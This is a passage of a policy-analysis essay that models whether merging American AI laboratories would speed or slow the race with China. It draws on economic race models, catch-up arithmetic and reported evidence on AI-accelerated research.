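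A merger can delay the finish by at most *d*(1 − *r*) months, or three in this example. A temporary slowdown therefore cannot lose the race for a state whose lead is longer than that. In June 2026, Neo Research estimated that the best-known Chinese model was three to six months behind the Western frontier. If that were also the American lead in time, the United States could absorb a reorganisation that set it back three months, though with nothing to spare if its lead were only three months. It could not safely absorb one that set it back nine months.

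### A narrow gap is different from a near finish

In the table, every state that is ahead before the merger would have won without it. The merger could widen or narrow its winning margin, or make it lose the race. But real governments don't know their lead this precisely, so a state that believes it is ahead may still want the merger as insurance.

Suppose a government's estimate of its lead is uncertain, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of three months. In the main example, a merger loses two months if six months of work remain and saves four if 24 remain. The chances of winning are then:

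| Estimated lead | No merger | Merger with 6 months of work left | Merger with 24 months of work left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months ahead | 84% | 63% | 99% |
| Level | 50% | 25% | 91% |
| 3 months behind | 16% | 5% | 63% |

Whether the merger gains or loses time depends on how close the race is to its finish. The gap between the competitors determines how much each month gained or lost changes the state's chance of winning. A narrow gap therefore makes a badly timed merger more dangerous and a well-timed one more valuable. If the state were 12 months ahead instead, its chance of winning would be above 99 per cent in all three columns.

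A close race is as much a reason to want more speed as it is to avoid delay. The argument against centralising is flawed because it includes only the second reason. If two nearly level rivals have three years of work left, the one that merges its AI projects well will probably win.

States that are behind may also have reason to accept a merger that would delay the project on average. Suppose a laboratory has 18 months of work left at its current speed, and a merger is equally likely to go well or badly. If it goes well, the merger takes six months, during which work continues at 90 per cent of that speed. If it goes badly, it takes 18 months, with work at half speed. If work then runs at 1.5 times the original speed, the project finishes after 14.4 months in the good case and 24 in the bad one. The average is 19.2 months, compared with 18 for the laboratory alone.

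A state three months behind still benefits from this gamble. Its rival finishes after 15 months, so a merger raises its chance of winning from zero to 50 per cent. For a state three months ahead, whose rival finishes after 21 months, the same merger turns a certain win into a 50 per cent chance. But the follower's choice makes sense only if losing by nine months is about as bad as losing by three, because the merger could also turn a narrow loss into a wide one.

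In *AI 2027* the follower also centralises first. China is about six months behind and short of chips, and its government gradually merges the country's best researchers into one project over a year. The United States is ahead, and the White House keeps a contingency plan to pool compute if that lead is threatened. These fictional choices fit the arithmetic, but they are not evidence about what governments would do.

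The White House doesn't draw up the American plan until August 2027, though, and in the version of the story where the race continues, superintelligence arrives that December. Suppose four months of work remain, and a merger would halve the pace during the reorganisation and then raise it to 1.5 times the original. The merger would save time only if the reorganisation took less than two months. A government that waits for clear evidence that its lead is in danger may have too little time left for a merger to help.

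### How fast a follower catches up

The rival's speed may depend on what the leader does. A follower learns from the leader's papers, products and leaked methods, so it has less to copy if the leader slows down. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this by dividing the follower's progress into its own research, at a speed *a*, and diffusion, which closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap *G* each month. If the leader stops completely, the follower draws level after

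ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months.

A follower can copy the leader quickly while the gap is wide, but copying slows as the gap closes, and the follower then has to rely on its own research. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

That 12-month figure is an assumption that Gan took, along with the six-month gap, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The model then implies that diffusion accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. If the follower instead keeps pace entirely through its own research, it catches up in 6.0 months, or in 4.4 months if it also has as much compute as the leader. Nobody has measured which case is closest to the real gap between American and Chinese laboratories, so a leader planning a merger should not count on having a year.

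A merger normally slows research without stopping it. Gan shows that a follower can never overtake a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, not counting what the follower copies. In the main example, the follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. A leader working at half speed would therefore stay ahead, although its lead would shrink. A follower that copied nothing would need 71 per cent of the leader's research capacity to keep pace from six months behind. That follower could overtake a leader that stayed at half speed for long enough.

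In a constant-speed version of the model where diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress, a leader with a six-month lead would still be about 3.9 months ahead after working at half speed for six months, and about 1.9 months ahead after stopping completely for six months. If the follower's speed stayed the same, the lead would fall to three months in the first case and to zero in the second.

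Diffusion reduces the benefits of a merger as well as its drawbacks. If the leader works 1.5 times as fast after merging, the follower has more to copy and speeds up too. The lead therefore levels off at just under ten months of progress at the leader's old pace, whereas it would keep growing against a rival with a fixed speed.

Merging also does less for a follower that mostly copies. If 80 per cent of its progress comes from the leader and the merger makes only its own research 1.5 times as fast, its overall speed rises by 10 per cent. Its overall speed also falls by only 10 per cent during the reorganisation, so the break-even point is still 12 months, but a state three months behind would now need more than 45 months of remaining work to win, instead of 21. This calculation favours the follower, because diffusion from the leader would weaken as it caught up. But merging might also help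 its laboratories copy faster, for example by putting their best engineers to work on the same foreign model.

Secrecy could let the leader delay for longer without losing its lead. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. A merged project might leak less than several companies do, but Forethought's researchers expected it to attract more serious attempts to steal its models, possibly before its defences were ready. A successful theft during the reorganisation would reduce the lead when the leader was working most slowly.

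### Falling behind before the finish

A merger that wins the race can still leave a state weaker for a long time. In the example with a six-month reorganisation at half speed, the merged project has done three months of work by month six, so it is three months behind where it would have been without the merger. It then makes up half a month every month and catches up at month 12.

A state that began level with its rival would be behind for that whole year. If it began one month ahead, it would fall behind after two months and regain the lead after ten. If it began three months behind, it would be six months behind halfway through the year.

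In Gan's model, a side finishes when it has an AI better than top human experts in every field. A leader that stops for 36 months while its rival secretly continues still finishes first, in month 39.6, even though it loses its lead after 12 months. Once the follower is ahead, it has nothing left to copy, and its own research is too slow to finish before the leader restarts. Gan notes that being overtaken would not be decisive in this example unless a temporary lead was valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it before either side finished.

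Some capabilities could be valuable long before the race ends. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, defence officials worry that a six-month lead might let one country's AI blind the other's defences in a cyberwar. Nobody knows whether six months would be enough. If it were, the state that started three months behind would be in danger partway through a merger that would eventually have put it ahead.

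The race may also have no single finish line. Suppose two countries start level, and each month of lead is worth the same whenever it occurs. In the main example, the merged project catches up after 12 months to where it would have been without the merger, but it needs about 20.5 months to gain enough advantage to make up for the year it spent behind. A later lead would not make up for something irreversible the rival did during that year, such as a successful attack.

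A government that cares about these risks has a reason to prefer a long, mild slowdown to a short, severe one. The gap opens half as quickly during 12 months at 75 per cent speed as during six months at half speed. But the longer reorganisation needs 18 months of remaining work to make up for the delay, instead of 12.

### When AI speeds up the research

Each month of delay means more lost progress if AI is speeding up research. The best public evidence that AI is doing so is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published it after spending about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff.

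METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an estimate, based on benchmark scores, of 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

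The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's broader range for the acceleration is 1.3 to three times. Even 1.3 times would be a substantial change over a year-long merger.

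In October, Google DeepMind reported that its research had not sped up significantly overall. Its report on the Gemini 4 Argon model drew on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed human editing. People were also still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

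The two findings conflict less than they seem to. DeepMind's internal index of model improvement, based on 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. This 30 per cent increase matches the bottom of METR's range, although it was not statistically significant. The companies also used different tests and periods. By the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was attributing the company's faster progress to AI's help in developing new models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Acceleration probably differs between laboratories, and a merger that disrupted the fastest one would lose the most progress.

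If AI doubles the pace of research, a three-month delay loses as much progress as a six-month delay did before. If the rival has sped up equally, it still gains the same three months on the merged project, but the merger has less time to make up the loss. Suppose 20 months of work remain at the old pace. In the main example, a merger would shorten that to 17.3 months. At twice the pace, the laboratory would need only ten months alone, but 10.7 months with a merger and the same six-month reorganisation. The merged project would therefore finish later than the laboratory would alone, even though the reorganisation is no slower than before.

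If AI also halved the length of the reorganisation, the break-even point would fall from 12 months to six, and the merger would save time again. Some parts of a reorganisation could speed up that much. Before METR's assessment, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on other kinds of work and on compute. Converting code to run on another company's chips is mostly engineering, so AI might speed it up more than it speeds up research. AI would do much less to shorten a court case or a dispute over who runs the project.

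Losing staff would still do more damage today than in the *AI 2027* scenario, where by June 2027 removing every human researcher from the leading company would only halve the speed of its research. METR heard that AI mainly assists Anthropic's researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, and DeepMind's figures show how much its staff still have to correct AI's work.

A delay could do less harm if AI speeds up the leader's research more than its rival's. In August 2027 in the scenario, AI speeds up algorithmic research 25-fold at the leading American company and tenfold at its Chinese rival. If a merger halved the American company's pace, its algorithmic research would still be about a quarter faster than its rival's. If the rival had the larger multiplier, even a short slowdown could leave the American company too far behind to catch up.

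Forecasts from people close to the laboratories put the remaining work near or below the main example's 12-month break-even point, at least if the race ends at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops its own successors without human help. According to iXBT, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told Gladstone AI, in a survey for a report published in October, that they expected this to begin in three to 12 months. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data and thought its research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028, about 15 months from December 2026.

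With 15 months of work left, the merger in the main example would save one month. A gentle reorganisation, in which work ran at 90 per cent speed for six months, would save 2.6 months. With only six months of work left, both would lose time. A government could not tell in advance which of these forecasts was right.

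## What race models predict about timing and effort

The calculations so far treat each side's effort as fixed. In a real race, a laboratory may spend more because a rival is close, or give up because the rival is too far ahead. Economists have modelled these responses since the late 1970s, first for patents and more recently for AI. None of the models below includes a government's choice of when to merge its projects or the delay caused by reorganisation, so any conclusions about centralisation are inferences from them.

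### Rivalry and speed in research races

Glenn Loury published one of the first models in 1979. In it, several firms look for the same discovery, and the first to make it wins a patent while the others get nothing. Each firm decides once, at the start, how much to invest, and a larger investment gives it a higher chance of success each year. When more firms compete, each invests less because it is less likely to win. The discovery still comes sooner on average because more firms are looking for it.

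In Tom Lee and Louis Wilde's 1980 model, firms pay running costs until one of them wins, instead of a single sum at the start as in the earlier model. Having more rivals makes each firm spend more, because it expects the race to end sooner and so expects to pay those costs for less time. Both models predict that rivalry speeds up discovery, but their predictions differ on how it affects each firm's effort. AI laboratories fall somewhere between the two models, since they pay for data centres in advance and for salaries and electricity throughout.

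Lee and Wilde's model can show what a merger might do to effort, although they did not study mergers. Suppose two domestic laboratories and one foreign one race for a prize worth $100 billion. A success rate of *h* a year costs a laboratory $100*h*² billion a year, and all three discount the future at 5 per cent a year. Each does best by spending $16.4 billion a year, and the discovery takes ten months on average.

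Suppose the two domestic laboratories merge under one owner, who keeps both running but gains no efficiency. The owner does best by cutting spending on each to $8.8 billion, and the foreign laboratory cuts its own to $14.8 billion. The discovery then takes 12 months on average, and the domestic side's chance of making it first falls from 67 to 61 per cent.

As in the lottery contest, domestic rivalry no longer drives spending after the merger. If a government let the merged project weigh costs against benefits as a company would, the project would put in less effort, which would offset some of the speed gained by pooling.

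### When a small lead ends the race

In these two models nobody is ever ahead, because progress is all or nothing. Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole studied races with a leader in 1983. In their model, firms gain experience as they work, and each can see how much the other has. If the follower has no way to overtake, even a tiny lead can end the race, because the follower expects to lose whatever it spends and drops out at once. The race continues if the follower can jump ahead, for example by making an intermediate breakthrough first or by speeding up before the leader notices.

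Christopher Harris and John Vickers reached a similar result in 1985 for a race without luck, in which two competitors take turns to advance towards a finish. A competitor that is too far behind gives up, and the leader continues at the pace it would choose without a rival. In their 1987 model, progress depends partly on luck, so the follower still has a chance and keeps trying. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows.

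A two-stage version of the earlier example shows how large these effects can be. Two laboratories compete for the same prize with the same costs as before, but each must now make two advances in sequence.

| Advances still needed | Leader's or first laboratory's spending | Other laboratory's spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two each | $3.1 billion a year | $3.1 billion a year |
| One and two | $5.5 billion a year | $1.6 billion a year |
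| One each | $12.1 billion a year | $12.1 billion a year |

Competitors spend the most when the gap between them is narrow and the finish is near. When the gap is narrow but more work remains, they spend only a quarter as much. A state that merged its laboratories when both sides needed one more advance would therefore slow down just as its rival was spending the most.

If one laboratory completes its first advance before the other does, the follower's chance of winning drops from 50 to 17 per cent. A reorganisation that set a state back one stage in such a race would do lasting damage to its chance of winning, even though the leader would then spend less than if the two were level.

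These models probably exaggerate how readily a state would give up, because AI is still useful to a country that comes second. A follower might also merge to try to jump ahead, rather than drop out.

### Waiting and preemption

A merger is hard to undo, and nobody can be sure beforehand how well it will work. Economists analyse such decisions with the theory of real options. A firm that postpones an irreversible investment can learn more and avoid a mistake, so it should often wait even when investing now would be profitable. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, working paper 2000, journal version 2002) extends this theory to a firm whose competitor might invest first.

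In the model, two firms each choose when to start a research project. A project has a constant success rate once it is running, and the first firm to succeed wins a patent whose value rises and falls at random. Each firm waits until the patent reaches a certain value, called its trigger, and then invests. For a firm without a rival, the trigger is

β/(β − 1) × (*r* + *h* − μ)/*h* × *K*,

where *K* is the cost of the project, *h* its success rate, *r* the interest rate and μ the expected growth of the patent's value. The number β is greater than one and gets closer to one as the patent's value becomes more uncertain. Greater uncertainty therefore raises the trigger and makes the firm wait longer.

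Suppose a project costs $10 billion and has a success rate of 20 per cent a year. The interest rate is 5 per cent, and the patent's value has no trend but an annual volatility of 30 per cent. The project would break even at a patent value of $12.5 billion, but a firm without a rival would wait until the patent was worth $31.3 billion. With two firms, the fear that the other will invest first removes nearly all of the first firm's reason to wait, so it invests at $14.2 billion. The second invests at $34.3 billion.

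Competition doesn't always make firms invest sooner. For some success rates and levels of uncertainty, two competing firms can both wait longer than a single firm would, because whoever invested first would start a race that neither wants yet. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one breaks away near the end.

A government considering a merger could learn more by waiting, but its rival might merge first. Weeds's model fits this case only loosely, because its firms do no research until they invest. Investing therefore interrupts nothing, whereas a merger would disrupt laboratories that are already racing. Moving second might also harm a government less than it harms a firm in the model, because the rival's merger would slow the rival down at first.

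### Long delays between decision and result

Weeds assumed that research begins as soon as a firm pays for it. *Investment Lags* (1996), by Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange, examines investments that take years to produce anything. If a factory takes years to build, a firm that waits for demand to rise before starting will miss the early years of high demand. If the firm can also abandon the factory cheaply when demand falls, its losses are limited, so greater uncertainty can lead it to start sooner.

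Later research narrowed the conditions for this result. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, solved a modified version of the model and found that uncertainty discourages investment if the lag is short. If the lag is long enough, some uncertainty encourages investment but a lot discourages it. In *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, a firm that faces a long lag and doesn't discount the future invests at the same time, and on the same scale, as it would without uncertainty. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, found that a longer lag normally makes firms more reluctant to invest, but can make them less reluctant if the project is easy enough to reverse or its value is growing fast enough.

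A slow reorganisation has a similar lag. Suppose a government will learn in a year whether its rival is about to overtake it, and thinks the chance is 50 per cent. Merging does 2 units of harm through lost research, and a year in danger without a merged project does 10.

- If a merger takes effect immediately, the government should wait. It will pay 2 only if the danger appears, so waiting costs 1 on average, compared with 2 for merging now.
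- If a merger takes a year, waiting costs 6 on average, because the government has a 50 per cent chance of paying 2 for the merger and 10 for the dangerous year. Merging now costs 2, plus 1 to undo the merger if it proves unnecessary, or 2.5 on average. The government should start now.
- If undoing the merger costs 12 instead of 1, merging now costs 8 on average, and the government should wait after all.

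The time a merger takes is therefore a reason to start early mainly if the government could easily reverse the merger. That seems unlikely once senior researchers have left and the companies' investors have sold their shares. The investment models also leave out a drawback of starting early, because building a new factory doesn't slow down the old one, whereas merging the companies could slow their current work.

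### How the number of competitors affects AI races

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early formal model of an AI race that many later papers build on. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is one minus the winner's safety level. The model also includes *enmity*, which measures how much a team dislikes losing. A team with an enmity of zero doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of one considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model treats a disaster as equally bad for every team.

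If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level of

Δ/*e*,

or 1 if that is lower. Here Δ is its lead in capability over the second team, and *e* is enmity. If it chose more safety than this, the second team would prefer to cut its own safety and win. With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75 per cent. Doubling the lead reduces the risk to 50 per cent.

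Adding teams tends to shrink the leading team's advantage. If enmity is at its maximum and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average risk of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 86 per cent with six. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the risks fall to 50 and 83 per cent. Information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous because teams that know they are nearly level take more risks to win.

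The model is static, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*. Each team makes one choice and can't respond to what the others do. A merger that increased a country's lead would let that country take more safety precautions, but a static model can't show the lead shrinking during the reorganisation and growing afterwards.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Firms race if there are more than a critical number of them, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would also affect firms that stayed out, so they "may as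 well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

This model comes closer to describing centralisation than the others, because it treats consolidation as a possible policy. It predicts that dividing the same resources among fewer firms makes AI development slower and safer. But a government that merged its companies to beat a foreign rival would want them to go faster. The slowdown in the model comes from weaker competition, so unlike a reorganisation delay, it would last as long as the new structure did.

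Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, while the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors. A government project that put safety first could also lead private firms to be more careful, but it would add a competitor rather than merge the existing ones.

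Having fewer competitors makes the race safer in some models but not all. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) considers players whose activity could cross an unknown threshold and threaten everyone's survival. In its model, the danger comes from having at least two players, and adding more makes the race less reckless. If that is right, merging domestic laboratories would not remove the danger while a foreign competitor remained.

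*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* puts numbers on how competition affects speed. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Slowing down reduces the risk of catastrophe for everyone, but makes the laboratory less likely to win a commercial prize. A laboratory accepts another month's delay only if the month reduces the cumulative danger by at least

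*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the value of a head start in winning the prize, and π the prize's share of the total at stake. This threshold is 5.0 per cent with two laboratories, 8.3 per cent with three and 10.6 per cent with four. A common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint payoff would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 per cent.

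| Number of laboratories | Share of compute for capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures in the table are illustrations, not forecasts. The row for three laboratories is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the paper adjusts κ to match it. The other rows follow from that choice and from further assumptions about how quickly research and safety knowledge advance.

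Each laboratory keeps its own compute in the model, so going from three laboratories to two does not pool anything. But the same equations can be used to compare the effect of pooling compute with the effect of weaker competition. If three equal laboratories merged and still spent half of their compute on capability research, they would finish in about 12.5 months instead of 18. If the merged project cut that share to 17 per cent, it would again need 18 months, plus any delay from reorganisation. At 11 per cent, the share in a race between two laboratories, it would need about 20 months. Whether a merger speeds up research in this model therefore depends heavily on how much competition remains, including from abroad.

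### Deploying first when everyone shares the danger

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026, first drafted in December 2025) models when a competitor would deploy AGI if waiting made it safer. Two players compete, and the first to deploy gets most of the value *V*, while the other gets a share *S*. Deployment costs *I*. The AGI is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it isn't safe, both players lose *D*.

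The player who deploys first expects (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the other expects *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*. Since the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same for both, it drops out of the comparison. Deploying first is better whenever

*V* > *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π).

But deploying first has a positive expected value only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π).

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If *I* is 10, *S* is 0.1, π is 0.8 and *D* is 100, players deploy once *V* passes 15.6, but deployment is worthwhile only above 41.7. Raising *D* to 1,000 raises the second figure to 292 and leaves the first unchanged. When *V* is 25 and *D* is 100, a player loses 12 on average by deploying and 18 if another player deploys first.

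The result depends on what each player thinks will happen if it waits. Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, and leaves out the case where both wait. If both waited until π reached 0.95 and were then equally likely to go first, each would gain 1.9 on average in the same example, instead of losing 12 or 18. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that restraint can be stable if the loss from misalignment would exceed the gain from moving first. Tan responds that the players in their model are deciding whether to start a race, while those in Tan's model are already in one.

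The size of a catastrophe matters again if a player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose the player believes its AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. With *S* at zero and the other figures unchanged, it would deploy at any positive *V* instead of waiting for it to reach 12.5. A government that thought only its own project was safe might therefore act sooner the more it feared a catastrophe.

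*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) extends Tan's model to laboratories that share compute, data and methods. Sharing immediately raises the value of both laboratories' AI but leaves the deployment threshold unchanged. If two laboratories have AI worth 10 each and sharing raises the total by 60 per cent, each then has AI worth 16. Both are now past the threshold of 15.6 in the example above, and one of them deploys at once, at an expected loss.

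Of these models, Kapelko's comes closest to pooling, but its laboratories stay separate and gain from sharing immediately. In a real merger, the gain would come after the reorganisation. If safety research continued during that time, the delay would make deployment safer, provided that no rival deployed first.

### Stopping or slowing down

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same constant speed, and each decides when to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the higher the annual risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the firms can see each other stop, neither continues beyond the point where the proportional gain in profit from advancing further equals the risk. In one example, that point comes at time

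*T* = (1/κ) × ln((β + γ/2)/λ).

β measures how fast a firm's prize grows as its own technology improves, and γ measures how strongly its market share depends on being ahead. The risk of disaster starts at λ and grows at rate κ. Suppose β is 0.3, κ is 0.4 and λ is 0.2, with time in years. If being ahead makes no difference to market share (γ = 0), the firms stop after 1.0 year, with a 22 per cent chance of disaster by then. If γ is 1, they may continue for up to 3.5 years, and the chance of disaster could reach 78 per cent.

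In the model, the firms can stop together only because each sees the other stop. If it takes long enough for a firm to learn that its rival has stopped, the first to stop would fall behind before the other responded, so both may keep going until a disaster happens. The model can't represent a reorganisation, because its firms either race at full speed or stop permanently.

In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firms can slow down, pause and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm has got ahead of it. Two level firms do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing only if the effective annual risk is at least

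(1 − *g*) × *n*,

where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and *n* is the yearly growth in profits if both firms race. If *g* is 0.5 and profits would grow by 20 per cent a year, the risk has to be at least 10 per cent a year.

Of racing and pacing, only racing is stable when the risk is low. Both are stable at intermediate levels of risk, and only pacing is stable at high levels. Pacing becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities, because a firm could build a bigger lead before its rival responded.

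Unlike the firms in *Racing to Ruin*, the competitors in this model can work slowly for a time and then speed up, as a merged project would. But they slow down to let safety research catch up, and their top speed afterwards is the same as before. A government might accept a temporary slowdown more readily if it believed that racing was dangerous for both sides, but the model doesn't cover whether a later speed-up from pooling resources would make up for the delay.

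### An experiment on falling behind

Formal models assume that competitors calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simplified race. They paired participants, and in each round both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

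Choosing Unsafe also paid more in each round, but it raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A setback affected only that player.

The data supported neither of the two main preregistered predictions. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The findings about falling behind come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 later-round decisions by 338 participants, so they need confirmation in a new experiment.

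The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their opponents. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. Someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 per cent of the time.

The effect of race position was smaller and less certain. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.34, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and was not significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, those further behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment therefore gives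 better evidence that people copy a rival's risky behaviour than that they take risks because they are behind.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about centralising. Unsafe development speeds a player up immediately and may bring a penalty later, whereas a merger slows a state down at first and may speed it up later. A leader anxious about falling behind might rush into a merger for the later speed, or reject it because of the immediate delay. Participants could also change their choice every round, while a government would find a merger hard to reverse. They decided alone, without the officials, company managers and courts that would influence a government's decision.

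## How rival states respond

A rival state could respond to a merger of American AI companies by merging its own, spending more, stealing the new project's models, sabotaging the project or proposing a deal. The first three responses usually shorten the race, while sabotage and negotiation lengthen it.

If a rival centralises too, the race gets shorter only if enough work remains for the faster pace to recover the time lost to reorganising. Spending more instead avoids that delay, but data centres take time to build. China already uses state money to make up for weaker private investment. State-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of New York Times reporting. The government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more in 2025. In the United States, private investors put in $285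 billion that year.

A rival state can close much of the gap at once by stealing the leader's best model, because it no longer has to build one that good itself. The leader then has more reason to hurry, although tighter security may slow its researchers.

Sabotage by rivals slows the victim's AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how it could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. The threat of sabotage alone might persuade a state to slow down. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models a competition in which each state builds up its own chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff while trying to reduce its rival's. Chips are useless without power, so an attack on the electricity supply could do as much damage as one on the chips. Iran has already targeted data centres with drones.

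Negotiation lengthens the race if both sides agree to go more slowly and each believes that the other will comply.

### Why a faster project might allow a slower finish

In Forethought's analysis, Hadshar and Davidson treat the size of the American lead as the main influence on how hard the United States has to race. A country three months ahead can spend up to three months on extra safety work before its rival catches up. If a merger raised the lead to seven months, it could spend six months on safety and still finish first. Hadshar and Davidson think a pause would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks).

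China's reaction could cancel this benefit. China might merge its own companies, perhaps more quickly and efficiently than the United States, which would leave the American lead unchanged or smaller. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Centralising AI development could make theft more or less likely, since a single project could use the government's best protection but would attract more determined thieves. If theft would wipe out the lead, a seven-month lead with a 60 per cent chance of theft averages 2.8 months, which is less than a secure lead of three months.

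Domestic politics could cancel the benefit even if China did nothing, because a government that had promised to beat China might find a pause hard to justify. Hadshar and Davidson stress that this is uncertain, but their best guess is that a merger would intensify the race with China without making the United States much more likely to reach AGI first.

### What happens if both sides merge

Suppose the leader has 24 months of work left and its rival has 27. The leader needs six months to reorganise and the rival three, and each works at half speed while reorganising. Afterwards the leader works 1.5 times as fast as before and the rival 1.4 times. The earlier formula for finishing times gives four possible outcomes.

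| Who merges | Leader finishes | Rival finishes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | Month 24 | Month 27 | Leader wins by 3 months |
| Only the leader | Month 20 | Month 27 | Leader wins by 7 months |
| Only the rival | Month 24 | Month 21.2 | Rival wins by 2.8 months |
| Both | Month 20 | Month 21.2 | Leader wins by 1.2 months |

The leader does best if it merges alone, but it can't count on the rival to hold back. If only the rival merges, the leader loses a race it was winning. Merging protects the leader, because it then finishes in month 20 whatever the rival does. The rival then loses by seven months unless it merges too. Both therefore merge, and the race ends four months earlier. The lead falls from three months to 1.2, which leaves the leader less time to spare for safety.

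The rival loses by less than it would have if neither side had merged, so it may be content with this outcome, depending on how much it values extra time. Suppose both governments think extra time makes AI safer, and so would accept a worse position in the race for a later finish. If the rival values each month of delay at less than about 0.45 months of lead, it prefers that both merge. If both sides value it at 0.45 to 2.1 months, both would prefer that neither merged, but the rival still gains by merging, so both merge. Above 2.1 months, neither side gains by merging first.

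The result also depends heavily on the assumptions about the two mergers.

| Change to the example | Only the rival merges | Both merge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Rival wins by 2.8 months | Leader wins by 1.2 months |
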